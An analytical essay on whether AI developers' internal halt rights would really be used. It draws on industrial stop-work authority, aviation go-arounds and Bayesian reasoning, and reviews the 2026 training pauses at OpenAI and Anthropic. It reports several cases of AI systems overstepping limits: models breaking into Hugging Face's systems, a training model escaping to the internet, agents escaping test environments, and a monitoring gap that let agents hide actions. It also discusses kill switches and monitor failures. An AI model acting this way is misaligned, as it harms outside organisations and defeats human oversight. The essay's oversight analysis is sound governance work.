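# Evidence that an AI developer's halt right would actually be used

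## What is a halt right, and why is a written one weak evidence?

A halt right gives named people, or all staff, the authority to stop AI training, internal use or release on safety grounds. Leaders of companies that build advanced AI models can already stop work, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training (Fortune, 2026). Reformers want people below the leadership to hold this power too. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a single, centralised effort to build human-level AI, includes emergency pauses that technical staff could trigger as well as leaders.

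A company can have a written halt right for years without anyone using it. The right is nominal if the people who hold it would not speak up when it mattered, or if their managers would continue anyway. On an ordinary day nobody has cause to stop anything, so a nominal right looks the same from outside as a real one. Outsiders therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, and the written policy is usually the first they find, though it is among the weakest.

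### What there is to stop

Developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, the long first stage, the model learns from a very large amount of data. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results, sometimes while running code or using other software. The company's employees then use the model in their work, and after that the company may release it to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) groups these stages into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model can move to the next. A halt right that covered only release could not prevent harm that happens earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test, and holding back a release would not have prevented it.

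A developer that has written rules on stopping usually puts them in its safety framework, a published policy on which risks require which safeguards. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on GovAI's research blog, that eleven other companies have followed and that the frameworks have served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic (2026) describes its framework as "voluntary".

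### A switch, a manager's discretion and a right

OpenAI has built a system for stopping its models quickly. Every research job receives an identifier, and before the model produces output for that job, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. OpenAI's *Control Room* and NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* explain that output ends within 35 seconds of someone withdrawing permission, whether or not the job itself obeys a shutdown command. A company without this technical ability could not honour a halt right, but somebody or something must still decide to use it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that a researcher or a monitoring system may give the order. OpenAI has published no figures on how often either has done so.

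An incident in September 2026 shows that detecting a problem quickly does not guarantee a quick halt. A model in training found a gap in the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring software flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a human responder began to review the alert three minutes later. Someone shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI's explanation, quoted by NDTV, was that an automatic stop had failed, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". A faster switch would not have resolved that confusion, because it was about whether to stop the run at all.

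Management's ordinary power to stop a project is different from a halt right. The head of any company can shelve a project, with or without a safety framework. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in its policy that it remains free to pause development whenever it considers a pause appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). This is no doubt true, but it would also be true of a company that never intended to pause.

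A halt right lets its holder stop work without asking management. It matters only when the two disagree, since executives who already want to stop need nobody else's authority. Executives have clear reasons not to stop. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that AI workers were urging top executives to pause while OpenAI and Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. The companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to slow down together, and Chinese competitors might overtake them if they did slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus in the industry that no lab can realistically slow down alone. Under those conditions, an employee who stops a large training run loses the company money and reduces its lead over rivals.

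OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) contains perhaps the closest thing to a halt right in a developer's published rules. When monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". The rule has the merit that doubt leads to a stop. But it creates a duty to respond to an alarm, which is narrower than a power to act on one's own judgement. OpenAI also does not state in the post whether an executive may overrule the teams, or what protects an engineer who stops an expensive run unnecessarily. OpenAI published the rule in August. If the September alert belonged to the highest class, the teams should have paused the run about two hours before anyone did.

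Anthropic gives staff an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its framework and has a policy against retaliation. These measures protect people who complain, but they do not let anyone stop a run.

### The right to stop work in oil and chemicals

The best-documented comparison is stop-work authority, the right of workers in oil, chemicals, construction and similar industries to stop a job they believe is unsafe. In the usual procedure, described in Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority*, an employee of any rank stops the task, explains why and notifies a supervisor. Work resumes after someone corrects the fault.

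Stop work authority is widespread on paper. *Stop Work Authority*, a page of safety rules from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's largest trade association, says that "All workers have 'stop work authority'". The page tells workers to notify management if they are discouraged from using it or punished for doing so, but managers may be the ones punishing them. The United Steelworkers, a union with members in American refineries and chemical plants, quotes the API's claim in *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022) and notes that the API makes it "without offering evidence".

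The union then lists ten reasons why workers hold back. Workers may fear retaliation, including dismissal, face pressure or a lack of support from co-workers and supervisors, worry about delaying the job and costing money, or feel general production pressure. They may also believe that hazards are part of the job, that the decision belongs to management, not hourly employees, or that stopping will make no difference because management has not corrected the hazards they reported before. The remaining reasons are organisational: too few staff or unclear roles, no written criteria for shutting down a particular unit, and no training in when and how to use the authority.

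This list comes from a union that wants employers to bargain over the matter. It is based on a 2018 study by Weber, MacGregor and Provan and on notes from the union's own 2019 workshop, and it doesn't show how common each reason is. The union concedes that few studies of American programmes exist. Still, a better document could fix little of what is on the list. Clearer drafting would supply the missing criteria and perhaps sort out the roles, but it would not help a worker who expects to lose her job.

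Accident investigations also suggest that a written right to stop work is weak evidence that workers will use it. In findings reprinted by United Steelworkers, the US Chemical Safety Board reported that stop-work provisions were in place at several sites where people had died. At the Tosco refinery in California in 1999, a fire killed four workers who were replacing pipe on a tower while the unit was running. Management said the workers had the authority to stop the job and should have used it. The Board observed that such authority relies on individuals being assertive, and that they may have to contradict a supervisor's direct instructions when the pressure to finish is greatest. At a Colorado hydroelectric plant where a fire killed five people in 2007, the contract gave stop-work authority to the plant owner's employees but not to the contractor's crew. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling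 rig, where 11 people died in 2010, any employee could call a stop, but the Board concluded that workers are less likely to do so if they don't clearly understand the risks. It wrote that requiring a stop-work programme "does not guarantee the workforce will actually use it".

The Board investigates accidents, so its files leave out the times when someone stopped a job and no accident followed. The files show that people can die because nobody used a written authority to stop work, but not how often this happens. The Tosco case also suggests why a company might write down a right that it does not expect anyone to use. The union warns that employers too often phrase the authority as an obligation and can then blame the worker who failed to stop the job.

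The union's stronger agreements specify what happens after a disagreement. Under its agreement with the steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs, an employee who refuses unsafe work stays off that job while an arbitrator decides whether the danger was real, and the company may not discipline anyone who acted in good faith. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has no equivalent to the arbitrator.

A halt right is probably harder to use in AI than in industry. A worker who refuses to enter a badly shored trench is protecting himself from a danger he can see, while a researcher who stops a training run may be acting on an ambiguous log to protect strangers. The Board found stop-work programmes "prone to failure" against broader hazards in a process, as opposed to single unsafe events, and many of the dangers of AI are of the broader kind.

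In AI, Anthropic also dropped a written commitment in February 2026. Its framework had required it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The company argued that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead. Williams and Freund point out that an escape clause had already made the commitment conditional on what competitors did, and they had thought a pause unlikely anyway. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes significant responsibility for the change, acknowledges that Anthropic could always revise the policy, though it had let people think it was binding itself. This was a commitment by the company, not a right held by staff, but management could likewise delete a halt right that it had granted in a policy document.

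### How much a piece of evidence should count

Evidence counts to the extent that it is likelier if the right is real than if it is nominal. Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic:

odds after = odds before × (likelihood if real ÷ likelihood if nominal)

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that a company's halt right is real. (All the numbers here are invented for illustration.) Suppose also that every developer with a real right publishes a policy (a likelihood of 1.0), and that nine in ten developers with a nominal right do so too (0.9). The likelihood ratio is then about 1.11, so reading the policy raises the outsider's estimate only to about 53%. Publishing is easy and pleases regulators, so nearly everyone does it. A missing policy would be far more informative, because on these numbers it would rule out a real right.

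Now suppose the outsider learns of a documented case in which a junior employee stopped a costly run and management upheld the decision. Many companies with a real right would have no such case to show, because the need had not arisen or because they kept the episode private, so we assume a likelihood of 0.30. If the right were nominal, such a case would be very unlikely, so we assume 0.03. The likelihood ratio is therefore 10, which raises the outsider's belief that the right is real from 50% to about 91%. A sceptic who started at 20% would reach about 22% after seeing the policy alone and about 71% after learning of the case alone. The two would still disagree about how likely the right is to be real, but they could agree that the case multiplies the odds by 10.

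The value of a case as evidence depends on its details. If the chief executive stops the run, the case shows little beyond management's ordinary power. If the run was cheap, a company whose halt right is only nominal could also afford to uphold the halt. Repeating the right in several documents doesn't strengthen the evidence, because a policy, a blog post announcing it and a training slide quoting it all go back to one decision to write something down.

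### Why silence is ambiguous

An invocation is one use of a halt right by someone who holds it, whether or not the work then stops. An invocation that management refuses, or reverses before anyone has resolved the concern, is an overruled request. A halt occasion is a situation that met the stated conditions for a halt, whether or not anyone acted. The use rate is the share of halt occasions on which work stopped, and it is the figure an outsider would most like to know. A company that reports no halts has disclosed how often work stopped but not how many halt occasions there were.

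A halt right may go unused because there was no danger, or because nobody detected it. Business Today reports that after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its improved monitoring. The improved system would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before the breach. Staff cannot stop activity they don't know about, and before the incident OpenAI had not applied its monitoring to every run that used tools.

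People may also have seen the danger but lacked the courage to act. Peter Furst, a consultant whom Safety+Health cites, describes "pluralistic ignorance", in which most workers privately reject a norm, wrongly assume that the others accept it, and go along with it. So engineers who are worried can leave the same record as engineers who aren't.

Figures from Baker Hughes, an oil and natural gas company, suggest that many risks may go by without anyone stopping work. Its safety chief told Safety+Health that employees had stopped work on customers' well sites over process-safety risks 50 times in one year, 84% more than the year before, after the company integrated its safety processes in the field. Employees probably began to act on risks they had earlier let pass, since the wells are very unlikely to have become 84% more dangerous. But a company's own count can also rise because the company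 has changed what it counts.

If no occasion for a halt arises, a real halt right and a nominal one both produce zero halts. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the absence of halts should not change an outsider's belief about which kind a company has. Once the outsider learns that occasions did arise, the absence of halts counts against the company, and how heavily depends on how many there were. California's 2017 refinery rule requires employers to document every recommendation to shut down a process as well as every shutdown, which creates a record of refused requests. For AI developers, an outsider must combine evidence from announced pauses, published counts of halts, halt drills, attestations, the accounts of current and former staff, and the findings of embedded evaluators. Halt drills are planned exercises that test whether a company can stop work and whether its people would decide to.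 Attestations are signed statements by a board or executive that a stated fact about the company is true. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with some access to its systems, records and staff.

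## What do the pauses AI developers have announced show?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly announced that they had stopped some of their own work on safety grounds. These pauses are the most visible evidence that an AI developer can halt, and they show that its leaders will sometimes accept a stop even when they lose time and money. They are much weaker evidence about halt rights, because neither the companies nor the press covering the announcements has attributed a stop to an employee or safety officer who acted against management's wishes.

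### OpenAI's pauses

In July, OpenAI disclosed that it had earlier paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks. It stopped more work after the break-in at Hugging Face that month. OpenAI wrote in August that it had immediately paused inference (running trained models) on its research computers wherever its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code "fairly quickly", then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could resume.

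A test result led to the next pause. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model at that level can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. Under OpenAI's safety framework, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), such a model needs safeguards during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was therefore pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Other work on Astra continued, and OpenAI still planned to release the model eventually, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

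On 18 August, OpenAI announced a wider slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. A "significant number" of Astra jobs also remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, starting with work on safety and alignment (the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend). Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, as it later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026).

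The accounts differ on what caused the August pause. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, linked it to a model's escape from its test environment. Forlini reports that OpenAI told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and OpenAI's own post named both the break-in and the Astra result. Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave a broader reason, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model*, 2026).

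The cost of OpenAI's two-week pause is not public. OpenAI said that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not quantify either. The published estimates cover other expenses. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring, a continuing expense, adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the inference it monitors. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the break-in.

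OpenAI paused again in September, after the incident in which a model in training reached the internet and an automatic stop failed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal inference of the company's most advanced models resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents escaped from some of these environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had found before it restarted training.

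OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then training had been running again for 22 days, twice as long as the pause.

During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to "safety concerns voiced by its researchers". OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. KTVU does not report a cost or a new release date.

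### Anthropic's pauses and the pledge it dropped

Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had suspended some evaluations and some of the environments in which its models practise tasks during reinforcement learning. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Nolan gives no cost for the pause, but she reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April onwards, which must have slowed work on some of its products.

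The disclosure is in tension with what Anthropic had said two weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that on 14 August the company maintained it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. If the pause in training began soon after the July incidents, Anthropic had already stopped some work when it said this. The two positions may be compatible, because suspending certain training environments need not mean pausing a whole model. But an outsider who relied on the earlier statement could easily have concluded that nothing had been paused.

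On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay announcing a longer delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic would start pre-training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, to give staff time to improve security and alignment. Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress by January did not satisfy the company. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, adds that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse.

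Anthropic also introduced a shorter, more regular wait, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). After training any model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. The rule exempts safety research. Amodei sees the rule as a first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

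By Amodei's account, the gap between one American developer and the next is usually a few months at most, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, so the six-week November delay equals a substantial part of any lead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, six weeks of lost progress would equal about three months of progress in 2025. This is an upper estimate, because Anthropic could keep improving its existing models while one model's pre-training was delayed.

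Anthropic had no written pledge to pause when it made either decision. It had dropped its pledge in February 2026 because it feared losing the lead to less responsible developers. Amodei still holds much of that reasoning. In his November essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. He also asks for a law that would block developers from training or deploying models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. This is close to the promise Anthropic gave up, except that the law would also bind its competitors.

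The company slowed down alone nine months after it stopped promising to do so. Its leaders may have thought that a six-week delay fitted within their lead, or that the safety gain was worth losing ground for. In either case they made a new judgement, and they were free to decide against slowing down.

OpenAI formally had less freedom because, as Forlini notes, its framework had committed it to pause development when a model reached the Critical threshold. But OpenAI was already rewriting the framework when it announced the August pause, so that commitment may be no more permanent than Anthropic's pledge.

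In a smaller example, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. The table compares the five main stops at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Developer and month of announcement | What stopped | Stated trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment; the largest planned run; some work on Astra | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible Critical cyber capability | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run |
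| Anthropic, August | Some evaluations and training environments | Two incidents reported in late July | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal inference of frontier models | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' safety concerns | Not stated |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of the next model | No incident; a "higher standard of safety" | At least six weeks |

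### Who decided to stop

Altman and Amodei announced the August and November pauses themselves and defended them in public. Nobody has reported that either man wanted to continue, so the pauses tested only management's own power to stop work, not the halt right.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to an exception, because researchers raised the concerns that led to it. But KTVU does not report that the researchers could have blocked the rollout themselves, or that executives had wanted to go ahead. A similar, earlier episode at Anthropic is better documented. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying a Bloomberg report, says that members of the safety team warned Amodei in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round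 that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion, but he ordered more tests, a decision he called "painful". After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

In that case staff gave the warning and the chief executive made the decision. The account gives no evidence that the safety team could have stopped the launch if Amodei had refused. The episode is still some evidence that a halt right would be upheld, since an executive who takes an unwelcome warning seriously is probably more likely to uphold a halt he dislikes. How much more likely is hard to say. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50% of leaders who would honour a halt right would order a pause like these themselves, and that 40% of leaders who would ignore one would do so too. The likelihood ratio is then 1.25, which would raise an outsider's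 belief that the right is real from 50% to about 56%. In the earlier example, the junior employee's upheld halt raised it to 91%.

Employees can influence their leaders without a right to halt. In an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing AI development if necessary. According to Nolan, some in the industry saw the summer's pauses as a direct result of the letter. But company leaders supported it too. Amodei, two of his co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours.

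Staff also have real power because they can leave. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without its August pause. OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other senior people who had worked on safety or ethics had recently left. If Freedman is right, OpenAI's leaders paused partly because they needed their researchers' goodwill. But this power works through resignations over months, so it would not have helped an engineer who saw an alarming log and needed an immediate halt. It also weakens as soon as a company finds its researchers easier to replace.

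It also matters who judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, because that judgement triggers the duty to stop. Shortly before the August pause, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed severe risks. OpenAI denied this. According to ETV Bharat, its spokesperson said that research leaders for each area of risk now report to the head of safety. On either account, the people who would judge whether the next result is Critical work for the managers who would have to bear the consequences.

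Perhaps an employee started one of these pauses and the company later presented it as its leaders' decision. A chief executive has good reason to announce a pause as his own idea, and an employee who forced the decision may prefer to stay anonymous. Public announcements would look much the same whether an employee or the leaders started the pause.

### Stopping before an incident and after one

Most of the 2026 pauses followed a public failure. After a company's models have broken into someone else's systems, its executives have to answer to journalists, customers and politicians, and even executives who care little about safety may decide that a short pause is prudent. Such a pause is therefore weak evidence that a company is careful. It also comes too late to help anyone already harmed. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator who many people believe is an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the summer's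 pauses in a post that Nolan quotes, but added: "Next time let's do it proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events."

Anthropic claims to have done this in November. Lotz reports that Amodei stressed that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. If so, it is harder to dismiss as damage control than the earlier stops. But Amodei could still have felt pressure from earlier incidents. Between July and September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all faced disclosures that their models had hacked other organisations, in some cases during tests, and KTVU lists these incidents as the background to the delay.

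The November delay is also limited as evidence about rules, because Amodei did not claim that any stated condition for a halt had been met. It shows that Anthropic's leaders may stop when nothing obliges them to, but it does not count toward the use rate.

OpenAI's handling of Astra is better evidence on that point. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Tests suggested that it might have crossed a threshold, the written framework required stronger safeguards during development, and OpenAI stopped the work that lacked them. The company followed its own rule to its own disadvantage, even though it could say only that it had not ruled out the danger. The evidence is weaker because the test result came a few weeks after the break-in and OpenAI cited both in explaining the wider pause, so outsiders cannot tell whether the result would have been enough by itself.

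### Safety or strategy?

Sceptics suspect that the companies have commercial reasons to slow down. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article first published by The Conversation, sets out several. A slowdown could postpone strict legislation, such as a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to ban artificial superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones, from catching up. The companies have spent enormous sums on their existing models and would welcome time to earn the money back. And if progress is faltering, a safety pause would give them a convenient public excuse.

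This argument concerns the coordinated slowdown that Amodei proposed in September, and only part of it applies to a company that pauses alone. A pause by Anthropic alone would not hold back DeepSeek or Alibaba, but it could still make Anthropic look responsible to legislators or give it time to make money from its existing models. The theory that pauses hide a plateau fits poorly with METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as the year before, though METR relied on Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews.

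Critics can also point out that the pauses were partial. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some kinds of work and continued others, and Axios wrote of the two companies in August that "neither is stopping". A company that chooses what to pause can choose the work it needs least. A delay is even harder to judge than a stop, because its length depends on a plan that outsiders have not seen. They have Amodei's word that pre-training would otherwise have begun in November. A developer waiting for a data centre could describe the wait as a safety measure, and outsiders would see no difference. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but an announcement alone cannot rule it out.

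Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public when they announced their August pauses, and Nolan describes them as competing to look the most careful about safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share offering on 19 November and announced the six-week delay 11 days later. Its shares rose 15.9% that day. One day's movement can have many causes, but the news plainly did not set off a rush to sell. If investors reward caution, a pause costs a company less than one would expect from the lost weeks.

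However, the timing of the announcement does little to support a sceptical account of Anthropic's motive, because sceptics could have found a self-interested motive whether it came before or after the offering. Anthropic announced the delay afterwards, so they can say that it hid bad news until the shares were sold. If it had announced the delay beforehand, they could have said that it was advertising its caution to investors.

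The main reply to the sceptics is that the developers that paused lost time while rivals kept working. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and says the last of them leads an index of coding agents. In such a market, a six-week delay is a large sacrifice to make for publicity. Altman wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. The pauses are at least counterexamples to the claim that no company can slow down alone, although they lasted only weeks.

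An older case suggests that a pause can cost a company money and still improve its reputation. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei decided in the summer of 2022 not to release the first version of Claude, because he worried about the consequences and wanted to avoid starting a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. It also persuaded many people concerned about AI safety that Amodei was more credible than his rivals, and the company still benefited from that reputation years later. The decision may have been both sincere and useful to Anthropic.

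Motive matters in judging whether a halt right would work, because it affects which pauses to expect next. Leaders who stop for publicity will stop when the public is watching, and may refuse an engineer's request to halt a run that nobody outside the company has heard of. The delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is more reassuring, since Amodei accepted it during a funding round and under pressure from competitors. But it lasted only about a week, and the model turned out to be safe enough to release. No published case shows what the leaders of either company would do if someone privately warned them that a stop of several months was needed.

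A company's work during a pause can make its announcement more believable. While testing its defences in September, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's developers have since released updated versions and a public record of the flaw. That record gives outsiders some evidence, beyond OpenAI's own description, that the security work took place, but it does not prove that training had stopped during that work. For other repairs, outsiders have only OpenAI's word. Earlier in 2026, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on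 22 October.

Even people who welcomed the pauses did not treat them as a guarantee. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign and argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. Freedman thought the pause's length would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". The 2026 cases fit his description of "ad hoc decisions", because even when a written rule called for a stop, the company itself judged whether the rule applied, how much work to stop, when to restart and when to tell the public.

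## What can a published count of halts tell an outsider?

AI developers choose which pauses to announce. A yearly count of every halt would include small ones that would never get a press release, but a count alone doesn't show how often work should have stopped. A careful developer and a reckless one can therefore publish the same figure.

### Dividing halts by halt occasions

Suppose developers A and B each report four halts in a year. A had five halt occasions and B had 40, so the use rate (halts divided by halt occasions) is 80% at A and 10% at B. A third developer that halted six times on 60 occasions would report the most halts of the three, but its use rate would be 10%, the same as B's.

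A change in the count is just as hard to interpret. A developer that repairs its test environments will have fewer occasions to stop, so its count will fall as its work becomes safer. The count will also fall if its staff become afraid to call a halt.

A count of zero is a special case, and some simple probability shows when it matters. Let λ (lambda) be the average number of halt occasions in a year, and let u be the chance that any one of them leads to a halt, which is the use rate the developer would show in the long run. If occasions arise independently and at a steady average rate, their number in a given year follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events. The chance of exactly n occasions is then e^(−λ)λ^n/n!, and the chance that none of those n leads to a halt is (1 − u)^n. Multiplying the two and adding up the results for every possible n gives:

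chance of a year with no halts = e^(−λu)

A count of halts alone can estimate only the expected number of halts, λu, because λ and u appear in the formula only as a product. A developer with few occasions to halt and a high use rate can therefore look the same as one with many occasions and a low use rate.

Suppose a real halt right has a use rate of 0.8 and a nominal one has a use rate of 0.1. The nominal rate is above zero because even a developer that ignores its own rules will sometimes stop. The last column of the table applies Bayes' rule, as in the first section, to an outsider who starts 50% confident that the right is real.

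| Halt occasions a year (λ) | Chance of no halts if u = 0.8 | Chance of no halts if u = 0.1 | Belief that the right is real after a year with no halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 41% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.61 | 3% |

If an occasion to halt arises only once every two years, a year without a halt is likely whether or not the right is real, so it should hardly change an outsider's mind. If five occasions arise each year, a year without a halt is strong evidence that the right is not real, because a developer with a real halt right would have such a year less than one time in fifty. At the lower rate, it would take ten years without a halt to provide equally strong evidence.

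Outsiders rarely know λ, the expected number of halt occasions per year. If an outsider thinks that 0.5 and 5 are equally likely, a year with no reported halts lowers her belief that the right is real from 50% to about 31%. Someone who starts with the same view of λ but is already certain that the right is real will instead become 97% confident that halt occasions are rare at this company. A developer's admirers can therefore read every count of zero as a sign that nothing went wrong, and without evidence about λ nobody can show that they are mistaken.

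For this reason, one well-documented situation that called for a halt can be more informative than a year's count of halts. When a situation plainly meets the conditions for a halt, the chance that nobody stops work is 0.2 if the right is real and 0.9 if it is nominal. If an outsider learns of one case in which nobody stopped, her belief that the right is real falls from 50% to 18%. After three such cases, it is about 1%.

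The model oversimplifies in at least two ways. First, halt occasions in AI probably come in bunches, because one flaw in a test environment can let many agents escape in the same month. Bunching makes years with no halts more common than the formula implies for the same average, so the bottom row of the table is somewhat too harsh. Second, the model gives every occasion the same chance of a halt, although people are surely more willing to stop cheap work than expensive work. A developer that halts 45 of 50 risky small experiments but none of five risky large training runs has a use rate of 82%, which is not reassuring. A published use rate would need to report small experiments and large training runs separately.

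### The landings that pilots should have abandoned

Commercial aviation comes close to having a proper denominator. Airlines set criteria for a stable approach to the runway, such as limits on speed and rate of descent, which the aircraft must meet by a certain height above the ground. If it does not, the pilots are supposed to go around (abandon the landing and climb away). Aircraft record most of the relevant measurements, so an airline can use software to find unstable approaches in its flight data without waiting for pilots to report them.

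Pilots rarely follow the rule to abandon an unstable approach and go around. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, found that 3.5 to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue to a landing in 95 to 97% of those cases. The Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) says about 3% of unstable approaches lead to a go-around. If 4% of approaches are unstable and 3% of those lead to a go-around, 100,000 approaches would include about 4,000 unstable ones and lead to 120 go-arounds. An airline that published only the 120 might look cautious, because outsiders wouldn't see the 3,880 landings that broke its policy.

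These rates come from earlier analyses, at least one of them from 2011, so they may not describe airlines today. Blajev and Curtis concede that the studies behind their account of the problem are "somewhat subjective", but find them consistent with one another. Their own research on pilots' decisions used a survey, completed by 2,340 pilots, that asked why crews continue.

One answer was that pilots do not think the criteria are realistic, and some evidence supports them. Crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, and Blajev and Curtis acknowledge that the Foundation's existing guidance may encourage go-arounds from approaches that pose very little risk. However, a Foundation study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway, found that a go-around could have prevented 83% of them. In just over half of the landing excursions,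 the approach was fully stable and the aircraft became unstable only during the landing. The criteria therefore seem to flag many harmless approaches and miss some dangerous landings. A use rate of 3% shows that pilots ignore the rule, but not that the other 97% of their decisions were reckless.

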